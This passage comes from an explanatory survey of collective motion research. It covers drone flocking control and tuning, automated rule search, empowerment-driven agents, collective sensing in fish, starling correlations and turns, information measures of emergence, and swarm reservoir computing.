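The first part pulls the agent towards the target like a spring, and the second brings its velocity closer to the target's. He proved that with this term every agent stays within a fixed distance of the group's centre and all the velocities converge. No two agents collide if the group starts with low enough "energy", a quantity that grows with bad spacing, wide scatter and differences in velocity. He could not prove that the agents settle into a single connected flock with nearly even spacing, so he stated this as two conjectures.

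The target holds the group together because its spring, measured relative to the group's centre, pulls every agent towards that centre with strength $c_1$. This pull is much like the central force that Reynolds tried and abandoned because it stopped flocks from splitting around obstacles. Olfati-Saber's agents get it from the shared target, without having to calculate where the centre is. For flights among obstacles, he capped the pull so that it would not keep growing with distance. In his simulations of 40 to 150 agents, some flocks split and rejoin, and others squeeze through a narrow gap.

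He concluded that "flocks need no leaders". That is true in that no member has a special role, but every agent receives the same destination from outside, as Reynolds' boids did through the migratory urge. *Adaptive arbitration of aerial swarm interactions through a Gaussian kernel* describes drone controllers that also add a fourth rule, migration, to the usual three.

In *Sparse Stabilization and Control of Alignment Models*, Caponigro, Fornasier and colleagues (2014) pointed out that groups often fail to organise themselves, and asked whether somebody outside the group could then push them into the wanted pattern.

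### Thirty drones outdoors

In most of this theory, agents have exact and immediate information about their neighbours. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, including Vicsek, flew 30 quadcopters outdoors without such information or any central control (*Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, 2018). Each drone had its own computer, found its position by satellite navigation and exchanged data with nearby drones by radio. The positions could be wrong by metres, wind pushed the drones about, and the team designed for radio messages that arrived a second late.

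An earlier system, published in 2014, had flown ten drones. Their paths oscillated even in a circular arena, the easiest shape for smooth turns, and the algorithm failed at speeds above 4 metres per second because it mishandled the drones' limited acceleration. Communication delays make such oscillations worse. If a drone is flying at 8 metres per second, the position given in a one-second-old message can be wrong by up to 8 metres. A neighbour that responds to the old position overshoots, and the drones around it then react late to the overshoot.

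The new model therefore takes braking distance into account. A drone that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second, for example, needs 16 metres to lose a speed difference of 8 metres per second, but only 4 metres to lose a difference of 4. The farther apart two drones are, the more their velocities can safely differ. The alignment rule acts only when the difference is larger than the drones could remove in the space between them.

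This model has many settings that affect one another, so the team used an evolutionary search to choose them. The program tried 100 sets of values at a time, scored each with a simulated ten-minute flight of 100 drones, and based the next 100 sets on those that did best. Each search ran for 150 rounds, or 15,000 simulated flights, and took two to six days on a supercomputer.

The score was the product of six numbers between 0 and 1. They measured how well the drones avoided each other, avoided the walls, matched velocities, kept to the intended speed, stayed in one large cluster and kept any drone from becoming isolated. A zero on any one of them made the whole score zero, so the search could not sacrifice one requirement completely to improve the others. The best flocks scored 0.92 at 4 metres per second, 0.87 at 6 and 0.80 at 8. They lost points only on speed and matching velocities, because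 a flock has to slow down and turn when it meets a wall.

In simulations at 4 metres per second, the average correlation between the drones' velocities was 0.63 with the team's older algorithm and 0.92 with the new one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because the team changed the rule as well as the settings. But Vásárhelyi and colleagues write on their project page that complex systems in real conditions "must be optimized to hell to function properly", and that a slightly mistuned flock soon fails.

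The search also found that a gentler push apart that began farther away worked better than the strong close-range push the team had thought drones would need. No person chose that solution, although people wrote the formula that allowed it and the score that rewarded it.

In the field, the 30 drones flew at up to 8 metres per second among virtual walls and obstacles defined by satellite coordinates. The team reached 1,000 drones and 32 metres per second only in simulation. To simulate that speed, they had to raise the radio range from 80 to 320 metres and widen the arena from 250 metres to a kilometre. With a fixed delay, a faster drone needs information from farther away.

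Intel and the drone maker Ehang had already put on shows with more than 1,000 drones each, but those drones followed planned paths or orders from a central computer. Spectators might find it hard to tell this from flocking.

Engineers still use real machines to test models based on animals. Europhysics News (2026) shows one such test, with small Tello EDU drones in the indoor flight arena of the French National School of Civil Aviation in Toulouse. The arena has no wind, so the 2018 flights faced harder conditions.

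### Searching for rules

Vásárhelyi and colleagues worked on the inverse problem, which Langton had considered very hard. They wrote the form of the rule themselves and had a program find its parameter values. Other methods differ mainly in how much they leave to the program and what the designer has to supply instead.

In hand tuning, the designer chooses both the rules and their weights. *An adaptive weighting mechanism for Reynolds rules-based flocking control scheme* describes a drone flock whose rules had fixed weights, and people had to find the best values by hand for each new scenario. Trying every combination is rarely practical. Four rules with ten possible weights each give 10,000 combinations, and testing them one after another at ten minutes per trial would take about 69 days.

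An evolutionary search needs a score instead. Writing one is hard because people recognise a flock at once but cannot readily express what they recognise as a number. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* treats coordinated motion as a standard example of a behaviour that designers understand well but have no ready-made score for. Agents can get a perfect score for polarisation alone by flying in parallel a kilometre apart, or for closeness alone by bunching up and staying in place. Reynolds' definition of flocking, which *Evolving flocking in embodied agents based on local and global application* quotes, has three parts: "polarised, non-colliding, aggregate motion".

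The designer then has to decide how the parts trade off. Vásárhelyi and colleagues decided in advance by multiplying them into a single score. *Drone Flocking Optimization using NSGA-II and Principal Component Analysis* (2022) keeps goals such as high speed and collision avoidance separate and uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for solutions in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. The designer chooses afterwards from a range of flocks, some faster and some safer.

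In reinforcement learning, a program rewards an agent according to what happens after it acts, and the agent's controller gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The designer writes the reward but doesn't need to know what rule the agent should follow. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that such rewards are hard to design, specific to one task and apt to give brittle results. In a flock, a reward for the whole group also carries little information about whether one agent's last turn helped, while rewarding each agent separately may encourage turns that harm the group.

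In December 2024, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues automated part of the scoring of simulations with ASAL (Automated Search for Artificial Life). It uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of images and text. The user types a description, and the search adjusts a simulation until the model scores its images as a good match. ASAL can also search for simulations that keep producing new-looking images, or for a set of simulations that differ from one another as much as possible. In its version of Boids, a small neural network steers each boid, and the search sets that network's weights. The search found patterns of movement that nobody had seen in Boids before.

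This makes it much easier to explore what local rules can do. But the score depends on appearance, which was also Reynolds' main evidence. Appearance is a poor test for machines that have a job to do, because drones can match the words "a flock of birds" in pictures and still collide a minute later.

Researchers have also tried to train networks to reproduce a flock's motion directly from video. In *FlockWorld*, Koksal, Wang and Ustun (2026) trained a video generator on simulations of 100 boids, filmed from the viewpoints of several members at once. They gave it a short opening and each filmed boid's recorded accelerations, and had it generate the next ten seconds. With ten viewpoints, it placed about 27 percent of the visible boids correctly, compared with 19 percent for a version that generated each view separately. A perfect video would have scored about 96 percent by their method of measurement.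 Small errors grow quickly in a flock, so the result doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the rules. For now, though, the few lines of code in Boids are a much better choice for anyone who needs a reliable simulation.

### Agents that resist alignment

Shah and colleagues tried leaving out the task altogether. They had each agent maximise its "empowerment", a measure of how much its own actions can affect what it will sense later:

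$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\pi}\; I(Y;\,U).$$

$U$ is a sequence of the agent's actions, $Y$ is what it will sense afterwards, and $\pi$ is the way it picks actions when testing its influence. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one could learn about the actions from the outcome. If four manoeuvres reliably lead to four different headings, the agent's empowerment is 2 bits. If its neighbours push it back to the same heading whichever manoeuvre it picks, its empowerment is zero.

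They simulated 125 agents moving at constant speed, with a built-in tendency to align with nearby agents as in the Vicsek model. Each agent could also control how sharply it turned. At every step, the program estimated each agent's empowerment, treating the other agents' actions as noise, and turned the agent in the direction that would increase it. For this calculation, each agent sensed only its own heading.

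With the alignment tendency alone, polarisation rose quickly towards 1, and average empowerment fell as the headings converged. When the agents maximised their empowerment, the average stayed much higher, and polarisation stayed near 0 because they had formed two streams moving in opposite directions. Polarisation is also near 0 for a disordered group or a ring of circling fish, so Shah and colleagues plotted all the headings and found two peaks.

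One plausible reason for the streams is that agents with the same heading pull back any agent among them that turns. Where opposing streams meet, these pulls partly cancel, so an agent's own small turn has more effect.

Agents designed to keep their options open can still flock. Shah and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 model by Charlesworth and Turner, whose agents try to maximise the number of different views they could reach in the near future. Those agents align, stay together and avoid collisions, although none of this is in their objective. The two models' objectives sound almost the same, but they produced nearly opposite groups. Shah and colleagues stress the importance of what the agents sense, since Charlesworth and Turner's agents sense the surrounding scene and their own sense only their heading. The models also differ in how agents move and plan, so the comparison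 can't isolate the effect of sensing.

In another run, 99 agents maximised the empowerment of one chosen "leader" instead of their own. They aligned with each other but did not follow the leader, which flew the opposite way.

### Lessons for designers

A small change in a setting or starting condition can change how the whole group behaves. In the two-bird example, the birds flock at a starting speed of 0.4 and separate permanently at 0.6. In the fish model of Couzin and colleagues, a slightly wider orientation zone turned a circling school into a travelling one. Designers should therefore test a range of conditions around their chosen settings and leave a margin. Vásárhelyi and colleagues simulated their best settings another 100 times at each speed. At 4 metres per second, the average score was 0.81, compared with 0.92 in the best run, and drones occasionally collided. The search had favoured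 a dense flock, in which drones stay connected and match velocities more easily but have little room for error. Before flying real drones, the team increased the repulsion by hand and accepted slightly looser coordination.

A flock can fail even when each agent succeeds. In Olfati-Saber's fragments, every agent has the right spacing and matches its neighbours, yet the flock has broken up. Polarisation can also miss a split. If a flock divides into two equal halves whose headings differ by 20 degrees, its polarisation is still 0.98, although the halves may soon be kilometres apart. Designers need to measure the job itself, which is why the drone team scored cluster size and isolated drones separately. *Adaptive leadership overcomes persistence–responsivity trade-off in flocking*, a follow-up to the drone work, likewise compares the density of the most crowded part of a simulated flock of 500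 agents with the average density, to check that agents don't bunch dangerously when the flock has to turn.

The designer has to give the flock an objective, and each way of doing so has a weakness. A leader with a fixed heading can steer the others only while they are connected to it. A shared target can guide even an agent that has lost its neighbours, but every agent must know the target and its own position relative to it. A score used in simulation lets drones fly without a leader, but the simulation has to include the delays, errors and limits they will meet outdoors.

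## Does a flock decide, sense or compute? (2005 to 2026)

Solving a problem that its members can't solve alone would be better evidence that a group thinks than moving in the same direction, which even shaken discs can do. Krause, Ruxton and Krause's definition of swarm intelligence can serve as a test. It requires the group to solve a problem that a single animal can't, and to do so because its members interact.

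### A few members steer the rest

Many animals in a migrating school or herd have never been where the group is going. Couzin, Krause and colleagues asked in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005) how the few that know the way could guide the others if no animal signals and the others can't tell which ones are informed.

Much as in the 2002 model with zones, the neighbours of animal $i$ give it a social direction $\hat d_i$, an arrow of length 1. An informed animal also has a preferred direction $g$, such as the way to a food source, and steers along

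$$d'_i = \frac{\hat d_i + \omega g}{|\hat d_i + \omega g|}.$$

The weight $\omega$ sets how much the preference counts. If an animal's social direction is east and it prefers north, it steers about 27 degrees north of east with a weight of 0.5, 45 degrees with a weight of 1, and about 63 degrees with a weight of 2. Uninformed animals have no preference, but they copy their neighbours, so when an informed animal turns north, the animals around it turn north too.

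The first few informed members greatly improved the group's accuracy, and each further one added less. Larger groups needed a smaller fraction of informed members to reach a given accuracy. Couzin and colleagues point out that about 5 percent of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest.

In groups of 50, the weight that informed members gave their preference made little difference when there was only one of them or ten or more. With five, a higher weight made the group more accurate but also more likely to split, because the informed members paid less attention to staying with the others.

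So far the group has not solved a problem beyond its members' abilities, since any informed animal could have made the trip alone. The uninformed animals follow the informed ones to a place they could not have found themselves, but Ioannou counts this as leadership, not swarm intelligence.

Couzin and colleagues also tested what happens when the informed members disagree. In a group of 100, they gave five animals one preferred direction and five others a different one. The group took the average if the two directions were close, and one of the two at random if they were far apart. Averaging makes sense when the ten animals are aiming at the same place with small errors, but if one food source lies to the north and another to the east, a group that goes northeast finds neither.

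When six animals preferred one direction and five preferred another, and the two directions were far enough apart, the group went the way the six preferred. It did so even though no animal could tell whether it was in the majority.

Couzin and colleagues then let the weight that each informed animal gave its preferred direction change over time. The weight rose slightly at each step if the animal was moving roughly in that direction, and fell slightly if it was not. An animal that started with a weight of 0.4 and never moved in its preferred direction would lose its preference after 500 steps. With this feedback, groups chose between directions that they would otherwise have averaged.

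Groups could also favour more precise information. When two sets of ten animals preferred directions 100 degrees apart, and one set made errors about its direction, the group tended to follow the other set. This may be partly because pulls in different directions partly cancel. Ten arrows of length 1 that point the same way add up to a length of 10, but ten that scatter around that direction by about 57 degrees add up to only about 6.

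If each of eleven informed animals independently has a 60 percent chance of preferring the better of two sites, the majority will prefer it about 75 percent of the time. A group that follows its majority therefore does better than a typical informed member, and it does so through interaction, so it passes the test. But a pair of scales would do equally well if each animal could drop a pebble into one of two pans. The group makes a choice in the sense that its direction depends on the balance of preferences, which requires very little of the animals.

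### How shiners find the dark

Golden shiners are small schooling fish that prefer dark water. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent Sensing of Complex Environments by Mobile Animal Groups*, tested how well the fish could follow moving darkness. A projector above a shallow tank cast a pattern bright at the edges and dark in the centre. According to the University of Bristol's *The effective collective*, smaller patches of darkness also moved at random, and the groups ranged from a single fish to 256. Infrared cameras, whose light the fish cannot see, recorded their positions.

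The score compared the darkness the fish experienced with what they would have experienced without following the pattern:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\langle 1 - L \rangle}{\text{chance level}}.$$

$L$ is the light level at a fish's position, and the brackets denote an average over all fish and the whole trial. A score of 1 means no tracking. Single fish swam almost at random, and the score rose with group size.

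Softbites' *Mob mentality improves animal sensing* explains how Berdahl and colleagues investigated what the fish were responding to. For each fish, they computed one arrow pointing towards the neighbours within seven body lengths and another pointing in the direction in which the water darkened fastest. When a fish's neighbours were mostly on one side, it accelerated towards them. It responded much less to the direction of the dark, but it swam more slowly where the water was dark.

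These two habits are enough to steer a school. Suppose a school 20 centimetres wide swims along the edge of a shadow. The fish on the dark side swim at 8 centimetres per second and those on the bright side at 10. If they stay together, the school turns towards the dark side at about 6 degrees per second, or through a right angle in about 16 seconds. A steeper change in brightness produces a bigger difference in speed and a faster turn.

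Each fish responds only to the brightness where it is. The gradient, or change in brightness from place to place, affects the school by making one side swim more slowly than the other. Fish in the dark slow down and bunch up, and Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) adds that the denser crowd attracts more fish. Simulated fish that only followed their neighbours and adjusted their speed to the light tracked darkness much as the real ones did, and larger groups again did better.

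National Geographic's *the real wisdom of the crowds* (2013) contrasts this with Galton's ox, where everybody's estimates of the weight were averaged. A single shiner seems to have no estimate of where the dark lies, so there is nothing to average.

The shiners are the clearest case of a group that passes the test. The fish themselves prefer darkness, single fish fail to track it, and the group succeeds through interaction. But Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2017), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, filmed schools of 16 to 128 shiners and found no significant effect of group size. They attribute this to the size of their fish, which were slightly longer than Berdahl's. A large school took up so much room that some members were bound to be outside the dark spot, and the school of 128 did about as well as one that size could. They tested no group smaller than 16, so they could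 not have seen an improvement between one fish and sixteen.

Puckett and colleagues also tested rummy-nose tetras, which did better than the shiners. A tetra's acceleration followed the light gradient more closely than it followed its neighbours, which suggests that each tetra can sense the gradient for itself, although this evidence comes from tetras in schools, not from tetras tested alone. A single tetra can apparently do what shiners can do only as a school. In simulations, giving each fish some ability to sense the gradient generally helped, but the school broke up when fish relied on it too heavily.

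### A by-product of something else?

The biologist Julia Parrish and the mathematician Leah Edelstein-Keshet asked in *Complexity, Pattern, and Evolutionary Trade-Offs in Animal Aggregation* (1999) whether all the emergent properties of animal groups have a function, or whether some are merely pattern.

A shiner may slow down in the dark because it is safer there, and stay near other fish because that is safer too. Slowing down in the dark slightly benefits even a fish that swims alone and at random. If a tenth of its path is dark and it halves its speed there, it spends 18 percent of its time in the dark instead of 10 percent. The school's ability to track darkness could then be a by-product of two habits that evolved for other reasons.

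That would undermine the claim that fish school in order to sense gradients, but the school would still find the dark when single fish don't, which is all the test covers. A by-product can also become an adaptation. In *The evolution of distributed sensing and collective computation in animal populations*, Hein, Rosenthal and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations based on data from schooling fish. Selection acted only on individual success, yet it produced groups that could follow gradients their members did not sense. This shows that evolution could favour the ability, but not that it did so in shiners.

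Another objection is that the mechanism is too simple to count as sensing. When a beam of light enters glass at an angle, the side that enters first slows down and the beam bends towards it, much as the school does at the edge of a shadow, yet the beam doesn't sense the glass. But a shiner slows down because it sees that the water is dark, and it ends up where it prefers to be. Berdahl and colleagues describe the ability as needing "only rudimentary cognition" in the individual.

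If other animals also depend on sensing as a group, splitting their groups could do more harm than the loss of numbers suggests. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Collective Sensing* warns that overfishing or broken-up habitats could leave groups too small to follow gradients at all.

### How far a starling's movements reach

Nobody has set a starling flock a task like this, so the evidence about starlings comes from observing flocks in flight. Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, reconstructed the positions and velocities of the birds in 24 flocks over Rome. The flocks ranged from 122 to 4,268 birds. Their average polarisation was 0.96, so almost all the birds were flying the same way.

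Cavagna and colleagues wanted to know how far one bird's changes of direction are linked to those of others. They first subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's own:

$$u_i = v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} v_k.$$

The remainder, $u_i$, is the bird's deviation from the flock. If the flock flies north and two birds both drift slightly to the left, their deviations agree. For each distance $r$, the researchers then averaged the agreement between the deviations of birds that far apart. Nearby birds agreed closely, and birds at opposite ends of the flock tended to deviate in opposite directions. Some birds must deviate in opposite directions because the deviations add up to zero.

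The distance at which agreement reached zero was about 0.35 times the length of the flock, or about 7 metres in a 20-metre flock and 28 metres in an 80-metre one. If a bird's influence faded after a fixed distance, this distance would have been the same in both flocks. Physicists call correlations scale-free when their range grows with the size of the system. Each starling interacts directly with only about seven neighbours, so distant birds must be linked through many others. The birds' speeds were correlated over equally long distances.

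Cavagna and colleagues concluded that a change in one bird can affect all the others, however large the flock, and that flocks are poised to respond to predators. But they measured a link between birds, not how well a flock escapes a falcon. The birds they filmed were gathering over their roost in what they call an "apparently purposeless dance", so the flock had no problem to solve.

The cause of the correlations is also uncertain. According to *Colloquium* (2017), a review of such effects in living systems, correlations in direction might arise because a flock can head in any direction, so nothing resists a gradual change in heading from one side of the flock to the other. Correlations in speed need another explanation. One candidate is that the flock is at a critical point, a balance between order and disorder at which small disturbances spread furthest. But *Marginal speed confinement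 resolves the conflict between correlation and control* (2021) finds that real flocks are too orderly to be near an ordinary critical point.

Magnets at their critical temperature have scale-free correlations too. Cavagna and colleagues considered their results compatible with simple rules of imitation and treated the "collective mind" of a flock as a metaphor.

### A turn crosses the flock

Some of the same physicists then studied how flocks turn. For *Superfluid transport of information in turning flocks of starlings*, Attanasi, Cavagna and colleagues (2013) filmed 12 turns with three cameras at 170 frames per second. They worked out which bird in each pair turned first and how much earlier it turned, which let them rank the whole flock from first to last.

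In each case, a few birds close to one another started the turn, and it spread from bird to bird. If a gunshot had startled every bird at once, many would have turned together at the start. In this first version of the paper, the turn travelled at 10 to 20 metres per second and hardly weakened on the way.

Standard flocking models predict something slower. If each bird simply adjusts its heading towards its neighbours' average, a change of heading spreads as heat does through metal:

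$$\frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2\varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the difference between a bird's heading and the flock's, and $D$ sets how quickly neighbours adjust. A signal that spreads this way takes nine times as long to go three times as far. If it covered the first 10 metres in two thirds of a second, it would need 6 seconds to cover 30. At a steady 15 metres per second, it would cover 30 metres in 2 seconds.

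Attanasi and colleagues argued that the standard models leave out inertia. A bird cannot switch headings instantly, because it first has to bank and curve. In their theory, the neighbours' influence changes how sharply a bird is turning, not its heading directly, and the equation becomes that of a sound wave:

$$\frac{\partial^2 \varphi}{\partial t^2} = c^2\,\nabla^2\varphi, \qquad c \propto \frac{a}{\sqrt{1-\Phi}}.$$

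Here $c$ is the speed of the turn through the flock, $a$ the distance between neighbours and $\Phi$ the polarisation. The theory therefore predicts that turns cross well-aligned flocks faster, and that raising the polarisation from 0.96 to 0.99 should double the speed. The 12 flocks fitted the prediction fairly well. The theory explains how a turn can travel fast without birds seeing the wave coming and timing their own moves, which was the mechanism Potts had proposed.

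Attanasi and colleagues call the turn a collective decision, but a few birds start it and the others copy them. The measurements therefore describe how a decision spreads and don't show that the flock as a whole weighed anything. A follow-up, *Emergence of collective changes in travel direction of starling flocks* (2014), also studied 12 turns, chosen because there was no visible change in the surroundings. This makes it easier to follow the turn from bird to bird, but impossible to tell whether turning was the right thing to do.

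Turns away from a falcon would be a better test. A bird that has not seen the falcon can escape by copying a neighbour, so turns that spread quickly through the flock might save lives. Researchers would have to show that flocks in which turns spread faster lose fewer birds. Attanasi and colleagues suggest that flocks may be so strongly aligned because they need to turn quickly and stay together, but they did not measure survival.

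### Measuring the flow of information

In a simulation, researchers can record every agent's movements and measure how much one agent's past helps to predict another's future. The usual measure is transfer entropy. For a possible influence from agent $Y$ to agent $X$, it is

$$T_{Y\to X} = H(X_t \mid X_{t-1}) - H(X_t \mid X_{t-1},\, Y_{t-1}).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about $X$'s next state. The first term is the uncertainty given only $X$'s past, and the second is the uncertainty given $Y$'s past as well. Suppose $Y$ turns left or right at random at every step and $X$ copies each turn one step later. $X$'s past gives no clue to its next turn, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing $Y$'s past removes it. The transfer entropy is therefore 1 bit from $Y$ to $X$ and zero from $X$ to $Y$.

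Transfer entropy is useful for identifying leaders. Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016), in *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*, simulated 100 pairs of fish in which one led the other and 100 pairs without a leader. Transfer entropy classified 87.5 percent of the pairs correctly, more than either of two older methods.

In *Quantifying and Tracing Information Cascades in Swarms*, Wang, Miller and colleagues (2012) used transfer entropy to follow changes of direction through a simulated swarm. They also measured how well each agent's own past predicts its next move, which they called memory. Information moved through the swarm in waves, and transfer tended to peak after memory did. They treated memory and transfer as two elements of distributed computation.

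Transfer entropy measures what an observer can predict, so a high value doesn't show that the group uses the information to achieve anything. An observer can measure information travelling along a row of falling dominoes, because the fall of one predicts the fall of the next, but no domino uses that information. In Wang and colleagues' swarm, the agents had no task that the waves could help with.

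Cavagna and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty, pointing out that a wave of panic could cross a flock without giving any bird a direction to turn. A bird that copies its neighbours' change of heading doesn't need to interpret it, because it is already moving away from the danger. This is a good answer when there is a danger, but without one, the copying may serve no purpose beyond keeping the flock together.

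### Does the whole predict more than its parts?

Other measures look for predictability in the flock as a whole. In *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010), Anil Seth used a statistical test in which one series of measurements "causes" another if it improves predictions of it. By his measure, a property of the whole is emergent to the extent that its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what the parts' past provides, while the parts' past also helps to predict it. He applied this measure to the centre of mass of a small flock of boids.

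Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, gave a criterion for what they call causal emergence:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;\, V_{t+1}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} I(X^j_t;\, V_{t+1}).$$

$V$ is the property of the whole, $X^j$ is the state of part $j$, and $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity gives about another. If $\Psi$ is above zero, $V$ gives more information about its own future than the total found by taking each part separately and adding up the results.

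For example, two lights can each switch on and off in a way that looks random from one step to the next, while the number of lit lights stays always odd or always even. An observer who knows how many are lit now can tell whether the number will be odd or even at the next step, but an observer who sees only one light can't, so $\Psi$ is 1 bit.

Rosas and colleagues applied the criterion to ten boids, with the centre of mass as $V$. They kept the strengths of cohesion and alignment fixed and varied separation, which they call avoidance. Without separation, the boids circled a slowly moving centre, and when it was strong they scattered. At intermediate strengths, small flocks formed and broke up, and $\Psi$ was positive. Seth had earlier reported a similar result.

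This result may not support the idea that emergence is greatest between rigid order and disorder, because the sum in the formula counts shared information once for each boid that shares it. If ten boids each give the same 1 bit about the centre's future, and the centre also gives 1 bit, $\Psi$ is 1 − 10 = −9. Rosas and colleagues therefore warned that a negative result is inconclusive.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, put the double counting right in stages. The first stage estimates the information that all the boids share by taking the smallest amount any one of them provides, and adds it back $n-1$ times. In the example this gives −9 + 9 = 0, as it should, because the whole provides nothing that a single boid doesn't. They reran the 2020 simulations with the same settings:

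| Avoidance | Motion | $\Psi$ before correction | $\Psi$ after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | circling | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | flocks that form and break up | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | almost random | 0.34 | almost unchanged |

After the full correction, the circling boids scored highest, though Sas and colleagues had expected the middle setting to do so. Which flock has the most causal emergence therefore depends on how far one corrects the formula.

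Sas and colleagues also measured six schools of ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, in a shallow tank. The average was about zero before the correction and 0.98 after its first stage. They count this as a success, since the schools were visibly moving together. This risks circularity. The correction has a sound mathematical reason, but if a measure is judged better because it finds emergence where people already see it, its results can't also be independent evidence that those people are right.

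A positive $\Psi$ is not a sign of cognition. Rosas and colleagues found a positive $\Psi$ for moving patterns in the Game of Life. They also state that their theory is about predictive power and is unrelated to Chalmers' strong emergence. A flock of circling boids, for example, can have a highly predictable centre without solving any problem.

### Predicting a signal with a flock

Some researchers have used a simulated flock to perform a calculation. The method is called reservoir computing. One feeds a signal into a complicated system, leaves the system as it is, and trains only a simple readout that combines measurements of its state:

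$$\hat y(t) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(t).$$

The $s_k$ are the measurements, and a program sets the weights $w_k$ so that $\hat y$ comes as close as possible to the correct output on examples where that output is known. The system helps because it retains traces of earlier inputs and mixes them in ways that a weighted sum alone could not.

Lymburn and colleagues (2021), in *Reservoir Computing with Swarms*, drove a modified version of Boids with something like a predator, whose movements followed the input signal. The boids fled from it, and the readout had to predict the signal's future from their motion. This worked badly at first because the boids are interchangeable and keep swapping places, so a measurement tied to one boid means something different each time. The team got better results by measuring the swarm at fixed points in space, with each point responding to whichever boids were nearby.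 The swarm performed best near the transition between two kinds of group motion.

In *Robustly optimal dynamics for active matter reservoir computing* (2025), Gaimann and Klopotek returned to a similar model and found a better setting that earlier work had missed. Performance depended mainly on how the agents settle after a disturbance. At the best setting, they overshoot slightly before settling. The advantages of this setting also appeared in tests with a single particle, so at least part of the useful behaviour comes from how an individual agent moves, not from flocking.

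These flocks transform a signal in a useful way, but only the readout produces the prediction. A person chose what to predict, and a program outside the flock trained the readout's weights. With other weights, the same motion could be used to predict something else. The boids never receive the prediction, so it can't help them escape the predator. A 2003 experiment also used ripples in a bucket of water as a reservoir to tell spoken words apart. The flock alone therefore fails the test, although the flock and its trained readout together solve a problem. A fair way to measure the flock's contribution is to train the same readout on the raw signal and see how much worse it does.

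### The case for collective cognition

Defenders of collective cognition can answer that most of these objections would count against brains too. A nerve cell responds to signals from other cells. It doesn't see the dark or decide to turn, and no cell contains the whole decision. Neuroscientists also measure the flow of information in brains from outside, and train readouts on recordings from nerve cells. Couzin (2009) proposed studying animal groups within cognitive science because the groups share important features with networks of nerve cells.

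As this reply shows, having simple members doesn't rule out cognition in a group, just as having simple nerve cells doesn't rule it out in a person. But resembling a network of nerve cells isn't enough to show that a group has cognition, since magnets share some of the same features. What matters is whether the result of the processing affects the system that does it. In a brain, other cells act on the signals and the animal moves, whereas in the reservoir experiments the result goes to the researcher.

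Differences in speed across the school of shiners make it turn, the turn carries the fish into the dark, and the dark changes their speed again. This happens without an outside observer having to interpret the school's movement. If cognition means taking in information and using it to reach a preferred state, there is good reason to say that the school has some.

The comparison with a brain is weaker for learning. Experience changes the connections between nerve cells, so a brain can learn to do something new with the same cells. In Berdahl and colleagues' explanation, the school itself does not learn. If food appeared only in bright water, the school would presumably keep turning towards the dark until enough individual fish had learned to slow down in the light.

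## The rules are tested on real animals (2008 to 2026)

Reynolds and the physicists who followed him did not need to measure how real birds behave. Over the next twenty years researchers wrote many more models, most of which combined attraction, repulsion and alignment in some way, and many produced convincing flocks. Only measurements of real animals could show which of these rules, if any, the animals follow.

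### Six or seven neighbours

Most of these models gave each agent a metric neighbourhood, so that it responded to every other agent within a fixed distance. Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues tested this assumption on starlings in *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007, published in a journal in 2008). They first had to locate every bird in a flock at the same moment.

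Researchers set up cameras on the terrace of a museum in Rome, facing the trees outside the main railway station where the starlings roost. Two cameras 25 metres apart photographed the flock at the same time. A bird appears in a slightly different place in each picture, and the size of the shift gives its distance, much as a person judges the distance of a finger using both eyes.

The hard part was matching each bird's dot in one picture to its dot in the other, since a flock may contain a thousand identical dots. Ballerini and colleagues added a third camera only 2.5 metres from one of the first two. The flock looked almost the same from these two neighbouring cameras, so a program could match about 90 percent of the birds between their pictures. It then used the geometry of all three cameras to find the matched birds in the distant camera's picture. For birds 100 metres away, the error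 in the distance between two neighbours was less than 4 centimetres. The team recorded about 500 flocking events, of which about 50 were usable, and analysed ten. The largest flock had about 2,600 birds.

Positions alone don't reveal which birds respond to which, so the team needed some trace of the response. They found that a starling's nearest neighbour is seldom directly ahead or behind. Its tenth-nearest neighbour, by contrast, is equally likely to be in any direction, as it would be if the birds were scattered at random. They took the uneven arrangement of close neighbours as a sign of interaction and measured how far out it extended:

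$$\gamma(n) = (W_n \cdot V)^2.$$

$V$ is the flock's direction of flight, and $W_n$ is the direction in which a bird's $n$th-nearest neighbour is least likely to be found. Both are vectors of length 1. If the birds ignored each other, $\gamma$ would be 1/3 on average. It is larger when neighbours are scarce along the line of flight. In the flocks, it fell to 1/3 at about the sixth or seventh neighbour.

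This could still have been a fixed distance that happened to contain six or seven birds. The team could test for this because the flocks differed in density. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 0.68 metres in the densest flock and 1.51 metres in the sparsest. If a bird responds to its seven nearest neighbours, its range would be roughly 1.3 metres in the dense flock and 2.9 metres in the sparse one. If it responds to every bird within a fixed distance, it would have about ten times as many neighbours in the dense flock. Across the ten flocks, the range in metres grew with the spacing, while the range counted in birds showed no relation to it. Starlings therefore appear to have a topological neighbourhood, meaning that they respond to a set number of neighbours however far apart the birds are.

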